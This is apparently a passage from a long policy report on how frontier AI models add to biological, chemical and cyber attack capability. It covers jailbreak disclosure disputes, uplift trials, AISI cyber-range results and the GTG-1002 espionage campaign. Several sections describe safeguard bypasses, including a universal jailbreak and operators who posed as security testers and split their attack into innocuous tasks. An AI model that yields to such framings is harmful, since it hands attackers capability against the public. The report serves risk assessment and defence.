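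Some critics gave little weight to the distinction between narrow and universal bypasses. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) simply observed that the restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks had failed within days. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because a restriction can fail without much harm resulting. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would rate at or near CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. By September, Anthropic had decided to let every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which is most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

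CNAS concludes that the government needs a standing process to reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to its severity. Officials could then choose a response between a patch and a shutdown, such as limiting access to users with verified identities. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks, in return for a smoother process next time.

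### The dispute over reporting jailbreaks

Amazon could take its finding to senior officials, but an independent researcher with a similar finding often has nowhere to send it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever security-flaw reporting programmes they have. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

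Google argues that such a programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also point out that a researcher can't use a rating button to describe the method that produced the answer.

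OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, but researchers must be accepted onto the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, outputs and findings. Secrecy makes sense at first, because criminals could use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes it, but the case for it is weaker after the fix. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

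If the people most likely to find a universal jailbreak have signed agreements not to discuss it, outsiders can't tell whether a lack of public reports means that the safeguards are strong or that people who found a jailbreak can't disclose it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has had time to fix the problem, and tell governments and other affected companies sooner. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already works much like this. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. But the programme doesn't pay researchers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has previously warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the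 black market.

They also object to developers grading the submissions themselves, often by criteria that researchers can't see. A company that admits to a serious jailbreak damages its reputation and may owe a larger bounty, so it has reasons to grade low. It may even prefer not to receive a report, since written evidence that it knew of a danger could help someone sue it later. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade brings them more money and prestige, so neither side is a good sole judge. Gleave's own organisation tests models for developers.

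They propose a published set of criteria with appeals to an independent expert, and eventually a clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected company and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Software security has had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute began accepting reports of flaws and coordinating fixes across companies. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. It can't make developers respond to the jailbreaks it passes on to them.

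## Biological and chemical weapons: what the models add

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to plan it, acquire equipment and materials, produce the weapon and release it. They may fail because they don't know enough, lack hands-on laboratory skill, can't get the materials, run out of money or get caught. A language model can supply knowledge, and it might make up for some missing skill by helping its user work out what went wrong. It can help less with getting materials, finding money or avoiding detection.

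Some material obstacles are shrinking without help from AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites the falling price of DNA synthesis, standardised kits and easy access to ordinary laboratory equipment. If materials are getting easier to obtain, a lack of know-how stops a larger share of would-be attackers, so a model that supplies know-how matters more.

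Nobody can measure uplift on real attacks, so researchers use stand-ins. More realistic stand-ins cost more to run, so the most realistic evidence is scarce and tends to be about older models.

### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about how to solve problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick every correct one. A blind guess succeeds about one time in 16 when there are four statements, and less often when there are more. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions within their own specialities, where they could use any resources except language models and colleagues. Claude models went from scoring below the experts to scoring well above them within a year, and Anthropic reports 48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

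This result matters because scientists usually learn troubleshooting at the bench rather than from textbooks. But experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, or may not notice that it has failed. The scoring is also strict, so an expert who gets one statement wrong scores zero on that question, even if the advice would have solved the problem. The test therefore shows that models hold a good deal of practical knowledge, but not that a beginner could get it out of them.

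Automated tests still influence release decisions because they are cheap and quick to repeat. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) drew on them to rate the biological and chemical risk of Beam, an open-weight model, as "Limited". Reflection AI ran each biological test three times on Beam and compared it with a dozen other open models. "Limited" means that Beam doesn't materially expand the threats beyond those from comparable open-weight models, so if those models already help novices a great deal, Beam could do so too and still get the rating.

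### Novices answering questions with a model's help

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether beginners can obtain this knowledge. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between web search alone and web search plus several frontier models. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer computer tasks. Most of these participants did a single task in one of the two conditions. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

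On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% with web search and 27.7% with models, which was higher than the experts' score. On a similar test about human pathogens, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, while experts scored 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts still scored higher than novices with models, at 32.5% compared with 25.3%.

Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, and this differs from a ratio of accuracies. Starting from an accuracy of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 gives

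$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.219, \qquad \frac{0.219}{1 + 0.219} \approx 18\%$$

This fits the reported rise in accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is roughly a 3.5-fold increase, though assisted novices still got more than four in five answers wrong.

The comparison with experts probably overstates the novices' ability, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, which a typical beginner lacks. All the written results come from only ten people, however many questions each answered.

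Models did not improve novices' scores on one task, a long virology exercise, where novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

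The models often did better alone than novices did with them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, nearly twice the assisted novices' score. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate how much it currently helps beginners. Uplift could also grow without any improvement in the models if people learn to trust them on questions they can't judge themselves, though that trust would hurt them wherever the model is wrong.

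According to the study's summary, 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. The full account supports only the weaker claim that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, and some of them may have run into refusals without mentioning it. Virology exam questions are also milder than requests for help with a weapon. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the only model in the study with Anthropic's stronger biological classifiers. The figure is good evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom hindered people asking advanced biology questions, but it is little guide to how those safeguards would have handled an openly dangerous project.

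Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to try elsewhere. But safeguards already block some legitimate researchers by mistake, and a vaccine scientist who got a false answer would have no way of knowing it was false.

### Plans on paper and the judgement of experts

In Anthropic's planning trials, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 25% when participants had the internet alone and 63% when they also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. *Human uplift trials* (2025), Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI companies, reports that each group had only 8 to 10 people, recruited through two contracting firms. It credited none of the other six with a trial of this kind.

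Anthropic reports that every participant in the Opus 4 trial still made critical failures, mistakes serious enough to make the plan fail. The grading rubric adds up points across the steps, but a real project can fail at any one of them, so a score of 63% doesn't mean that a plan is 63% of the way to working. Participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group. A 2023 experiment with a similar design had found no significant difference between plans written with and without language models, and Anthropic interprets the contrast as a sign of how much the models had improved. That is the most likely explanation, though the groups were so small that a few unusually able or careless participants could have changed the result.

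Anthropic also had biosecurity specialists from Deloitte question Opus 4 for three days. They judged that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon but still made errors that would stop many real attackers. They found Sonnet 4 only slightly better than its predecessor. Specialists can spot errors that a novice would miss and push a model towards the hardest parts of the work. But such exercises have no control group, so experts rate a model's help against their own idea of how the work would have gone without it.

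Later models did better, though unevenly. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 was newer than Opus 4.5 but did worse, so either the measure is noisy or greater general ability doesn't reliably bring more of this kind of help. The summary also reports that more than a dozen experts gave Mythos Preview a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, calling it a "force multiplier" that saves meaningful time but doesn't consistently produce new insights. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

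By mid-2026, Anthropic's main uncertainty had shifted from how much its models help beginners to how much they help skilled teams. It already treated its strongest models as able to help novices with known weapons (CB-1). It still judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons (CB-2), but *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the model's system card, says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. It also states that Mythos 5 without safeguards can give well-resourced attackers significant uplift. Anthropic considers the uplift from the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 limited for people who couldn't otherwise make a weapon, and is unsure how much the model might speed up people who could.

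Anthropic's automated tests are of little use for settling this. On the tests that follow the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish on a computer, its models' best scores from late 2025 and early 2026 were already above its warning level of 0.8, although weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4 fell short. Once every new frontier model exceeds that level, the tests can no longer show which of them is more dangerous.

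### A trial in a real laboratory

None of these studies required anyone to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, funded the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

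The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with all known language-model tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what an attacker gains after bypassing those classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

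The participants worked on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring liquids. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the fifth was measuring genetic material. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and made them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main outcome in advance.

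That outcome was completing all three core tasks. Five people in the internet group managed it and four in the model group:

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
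| Core sequence, later statistical model | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Typical single task, later statistical model | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The nine completions in the first row are too few to show whether the models helped. If the models doubled a novice's chance of completion from 4% to 8%, a trial of this size would produce, on average, about three completions without models and six with them, and luck could easily shift either number by two or three. The internet group would match or beat the model group in about 18% of such trials. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means the data are compatible with models that cut the completion rate by three quarters and with models that multiply it by more than two and a half.

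Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, many more than did. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

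The trial is much more informative about absolute success. The forecasts implied that about 21 of the 77 people in the model group would finish. Only four did, which would have been almost impossible if the forecasts had been right. That is a success rate of 5.2%, with a 95% interval that reaches only to about 13%. So even with mid-2025 models, a well-equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, probably no more than about one novice in eight could have done this work in eight weeks.

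The team later fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This is better evidence than the nine completions because it uses everyone who got partway. It is weaker than the registered result in one respect, because the researchers chose the method after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished. The ratio also does not compound across a sequence of tasks. Multiplying 1.42 across three tasks would give nearly 2.9, but the statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

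There were other signs of modest help. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner than those without. When the team broke the tasks into 22 steps, the model group was ahead at all but one, the last step of assembling the DNA. Partial progress means little in an eight-week trial, but a real attacker has no such deadline and might go on to finish.

Several features of the trial make its results hard to apply to an actual attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to find money or suppliers, or avoid suspicion. They also simplified some tasks and separated them, so nobody had to carry one project from beginning to end. These choices made both groups' work easier than a real attack. But participants couldn't study outside the sessions, ask an experienced friend or continue past eight weeks, as an attacker could.

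Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five days, so most of the work was done with models that their developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. They point to newer biology-specific tools that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, and they expect novices to get better at using models. The trial remains a useful baseline for later trials, but a developer can't cite it as evidence that a late-2026 model gives novices little help.

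### Is hands-on skill still the main obstacle?

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample from getting contaminated. Some people argue that lacking this knowledge is the main thing that keeps amateurs from making biological weapons, and that a chatbot can't teach it. Others argue that an assistant makes this less of an obstacle because it can answer questions and look at photographs during the work.

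The laboratory trial supports the first view in some ways. Models that outscored virologists on an exam produced no visible gain in completed work. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see a technique performed. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed they were missing out. Those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

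However, at least part of what held the novices back was missing knowledge, which a better model could supply. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half the novices managed it with the internet alone. Far fewer succeeded than expected at assembling DNA, which depends heavily on analysing sequences and choosing the right fragments and reagents. The models often got these wrong. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the correct ones.

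A small earlier trial is consistent with this reading. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, and it concluded that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested. A trial with eight people and simple protocols is weak evidence, but both trials found beginners who could pick up manual techniques without a teacher or a model. If so, the manual part of the work protects the public less than the first view assumes, and models are only part of the reason.

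If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, repeating the trial with much stronger models should produce about the same number of completions, because the models would have improved at something that wasn't limiting people. If knowledge and troubleshooting are the obstacle, completions should rise, most of all in assembling DNA. Using the models better should also help. In the 2025 trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded an image, so they never used the feature closest to having an instructor watch them work.

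Until someone runs that comparison, it seems most reasonable to think that the need for hands-on skill slows novices considerably but doesn't reliably stop them. It has never been much of an obstacle for people who already work in a laboratory.

### What Anthropic saw on its own service

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report offers some evidence on whether anyone with access to a laboratory is trying to use a model for dangerous work, which trials with volunteers can't show. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks and fraud to biology and conventional weapons. Investigators worked from flagged conversations and account data. They assessed uplift by judging, without a control group, how much Claude had added to an operation's speed, scale and depth. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found,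 so the cases can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

Five of the cases concern biology. What the users were working on, and what Claude contributed, was as follows:

| Research | What Claude contributed | Peaceful use of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape immunity, for a military research institute | Nothing to the original grant application, which the classifier blocked; later, editing of research outputs | Vaccines and treatments |
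| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study planning, data analysis and editing, over thousands of messages | Early recognition of dangerous natural strains |
| How poxviruses disable the immune system, at a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application, in about an hour | Weakened forms of a virus |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to optimise toxins | Help in developing both | Painkillers and antidepressants |
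| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computer-based design work and progress reports | Mostly medical treatments |

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm. All of the research could serve medicine as well as a weapons programme, and most of it took place in credible institutions. The scientists may not have known the final purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

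Some of the behaviour looks suspicious but could have an innocent explanation. Users hid their locations and registered with random email addresses, but Anthropic doesn't serve the countries concerned, so scientists there have to hide to use Claude even for harmless work such as painkiller research. The researcher in the last case told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports, which may have been to conceal a weapon, a patentable drug or some other sensitive project. The military institute in the first case is more worrying, though armies also have ordinary reasons to study infectious disease.

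The cases also don't show that anyone made a weapon. Anthropic could read conversations but couldn't observe laboratory work. The bird flu research was at a very early stage, although the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had the virus. The poxvirus case was a funding application. Anthropic says it takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its controls to do sensitive work, not that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

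The uplift is just as hard to establish. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical for the bird flu researcher, who used only weaker models. The poxvirus laboratory saved time by getting a strong grant application in an hour, but nobody knows whether the application succeeded or whether the scientists would have written it anyway. The scientists already had the training and equipment, so the cases provide almost no evidence about novices. The cases do suggest that the people best placed to misuse biology want these models enough to go to some trouble to use them.

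Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. This search is a better guide to the background than five selected cases because it shows how much of the work was harmless.

### Chemical weapons

Developers usually put chemical and biological weapons under one threshold, but most of the evidence concerns biology. The laboratory trial, the planning trials and the Virology Capabilities Test did not involve chemistry, and a result about growing cells doesn't necessarily apply to making a toxic compound.

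Biological and chemical weapons differ most in how their harm grows. A virus that spreads between people can multiply after release, so a small amount might cause a pandemic, whereas harming more people with a chemical requires more of it, along with more materials, production and means of delivery. Each of these costs money and gives suppliers or the police a chance to notice. Anthropic therefore thinks that an attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and that the authorities could detect them before that point. It considers its models less likely to enable a chemical catastrophe than a biological one.

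An attacker with perfect instructions for a chemical weapon would still need large quantities of materials, so a model that supplies the knowledge removes a smaller part of the total difficulty than it would for a biological weapon. This applies even more strongly to nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic leaves out of its main analysis because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does.

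The argument is sound for catastrophes, but it can make chemical misuse look less serious than it is. A single chemical attack could kill many people, though far fewer than a pandemic, without large quantities or repeated attacks. A model that made such attacks easier would not cross a threshold set at catastrophic harm. More people may also be able to attempt a small chemical attack than a biological one. If so, even a modest uplift per person could add up.

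Toxins fall between biological and chemical weapons. Living things produce them, but they don't spread from person to person, so their harm grows with quantity, as with other chemicals. The researchers in Anthropic's two toxin cases were specialists designing new compounds, and none of the studies described here includes a comparable uplift trial of such specialists.

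## Cyberattacks: what the models add

Most break-ins to an organisation's network go through similar stages. The attacker finds out what computers, software and staff the target has, prepares tools, and then gets in. They might trick an employee into giving up a password or use an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The first machine rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker collects more passwords and moves on to other machines (lateral movement). Finally, the attacker copies or destroys data to make money, gather intelligence or cause disruption.

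What a model saves depends on the stage:

| Stage | What the attacker needs without a model | Main saving |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Hours of searching for each organisation | Labour |
| Preparing tools | Programming skill | Skill for beginners, time for experts |
| Getting in | Convincing messages, or knowledge of an unfixed flaw | Labour for messages, skill for flaws |
| Moving through the network | Experience with many kinds of system | Skill and time |
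| Taking and using data | People to sort through large amounts of it | Labour |

A model helps less with finding buyers for stolen data or collecting a ransom. In the operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026, people still played a large part in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

### How cyberattacks differ from biological ones

A cyberattack happens on computers, so a model can carry out many of the steps itself, whereas novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had to carry out even good advice from a model by hand. The model does this as an agent, with software that connects it to tools and lets it act, look at the result and choose the next step. An attacker with an agent doesn't need to understand every step, so lack of skill is less of an obstacle.

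Attempted cyberattacks are also cheap and fast. If an automated attack cost $200 to run and worked against one organisation in a hundred, a criminal would pay about $20,000 for each success and could run the attempts at the same time. A failed laboratory project can waste months, so a low success rate is much less reassuring for cyberattacks than for laboratory work. However, most break-ins do limited damage, so the total harm depends on how many there are and whether any of them reaches something like a power grid.

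Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers. A model can search a company's software for flaws so that the company can fix them before an attacker finds them. A fix can reach millions of computers within days, while a vaccine takes far longer to develop. If defenders keep up, an increase in attackers' abilities may therefore cause less harm than it first suggests.

### Isolated challenges

Capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, such as finding a weakness in a website. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

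AISI also estimates the length of the longest exercises a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, but the exercises were too easy to show by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

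Skill at separate exercises doesn't guarantee that a model can complete a whole attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing them all is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$$

At 99% per step, the chance rises to 72%. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a whole attack much more likely to succeed, even though the gain might barely show up in a test of isolated skills.

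### Simulated networks

AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers with weaknesses for the model to find. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Going from a first look around to full control takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In December 2026 AISI added results from a harder range, Zero Energy.

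| Range | Model | Reported | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | All 11 completed runs |
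| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and finished in three of ten attempts. A later version finished in six of ten in May. This apparent doubling could be luck, because ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. However, the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one couldn't, so some improvement is likely.

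The results also depend on how much computing AISI pays for. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the first two ranges, compared seven models and found that progress rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who spent more than AISI on a run might get further.

The first two ranges are also easier than real networks in other ways. The model starts with access to the network, so it never has to break in. There are no security staff or defensive tools to stop it, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Security staff with only a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps would still stop about 81% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it had already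 been given access.

### A hardened network

Part of this objection doesn't apply to Zero Energy, a range that AISI built with the US security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Zero Energy has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found routes by themselves. This typically took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

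GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is likely above about 78%. Because every run used the same network, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would perform on others. The simulated company was small and kept everything on its own premises, while most real organisations rely on cloud services. It had automatic protection against malicious software but no security team. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons and left out software fixes from September 2026 onwards.

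A configuration error gave the models another advantage by letting them reach protected internal systems straight away, though they still had no passwords. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test future versions from both inside and outside the network. Until it does, the result is much better evidence of what these models can do after a break-in than of whether they can break in.

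The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test had no security team, but that limitation offers little reassurance to organisations that don't have one either.

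AISI ran both Astra models with their safeguards off. An attacker using the public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classes as Critical for cybersecurity, would have to bypass those safeguards first. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Trials with people

Few controlled studies have measured human uplift in cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks. Half had access to AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half did not.

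Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the two harder attacks. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with a model and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

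These figures suggest that novices gained more, but the trial was too small to establish this. If novices made up half the participants, there were about 39 novices in each group, and the margin of error on the difference in their completion rates would be more than 20 percentage points. An uplift of 18 points would then be indistinguishable from zero, and even a fairly large harm from bad advice would be hard to detect.

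The trial also measured help from models with at least some safeguards on. Half of the people with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. Someone who bypassed the safeguards completely might have gained more. Novices gained most on the early questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with basic skills and motivation. If that is right, models may help mainly by keeping beginners from giving up, and a trial that pays participants could understate this effect.

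RAND later gave the same challenges to agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

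This is strong evidence that the trial's results no longer describe what a novice can do. The participants had mostly used chatbots, so they had to understand the advice and act on it, and many of them failed to do so. With an agent, the person's skill matters much less. But RAND's second test had no control group, and researchers operated the agent. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on another model's earlier work on the target, so some of the times may be too low. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can notice an attack and respond.

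In a hacking competition whose results came out in March 2026, however, the benefit of AI agents depended on a team's skill. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that did not (Mitchell, 2026, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*). Overall, teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many, but less-skilled teams did worse with agents.

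Hack The Box didn't assign the agents at random. The elite teams that brought them had probably practised with them and may have been stronger to begin with, so the figure of 4.1 is likely to overstate the uplift. Weaker teams may have done poorly because they handed over too much to the AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) warns that people who do this risk acting on invented conclusions and wasting time. Experts can spot false leads early, but this advantage should shrink as agents make fewer mistakes.

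### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Real campaigns show how attackers use a model under real conditions, whereas volunteers in a competition know they won't be arrested. However, real campaigns have no control group. The best-known campaign was run by a group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and calls GTG-1002. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

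According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), human operators chose about 30 targets and built a system that passed tasks to Claude Code. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. The operators approved important decisions, such as whether to begin an attack or which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

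The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each seemed legitimate on its own. Together, these two familiar bypasses, false authorisation and splitting, worked long enough for the operators to launch the campaign before its sustained activity triggered detection.

Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins, including at major technology companies and government agencies. The group appears to have passed its access on to other teams. Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers. Some passwords it reported finding didn't work, and some information it presented as secret was public, so people had to check its results.

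Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. This is a share of labour, which is different from uplift. If people had to do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns, provided their labour was the limiting factor. That calculation ignores the time they spent building the system. It also doesn't measure how likely each campaign was to succeed compared with one run entirely by people.

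### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Many security specialists doubted the report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) describes researchers who called it overstated or even "made up". Others argued that Anthropic had played down the human role, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

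One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed up Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value". A more specific complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Without them, outsiders could not confirm Anthropic's account or use it to protect themselves.

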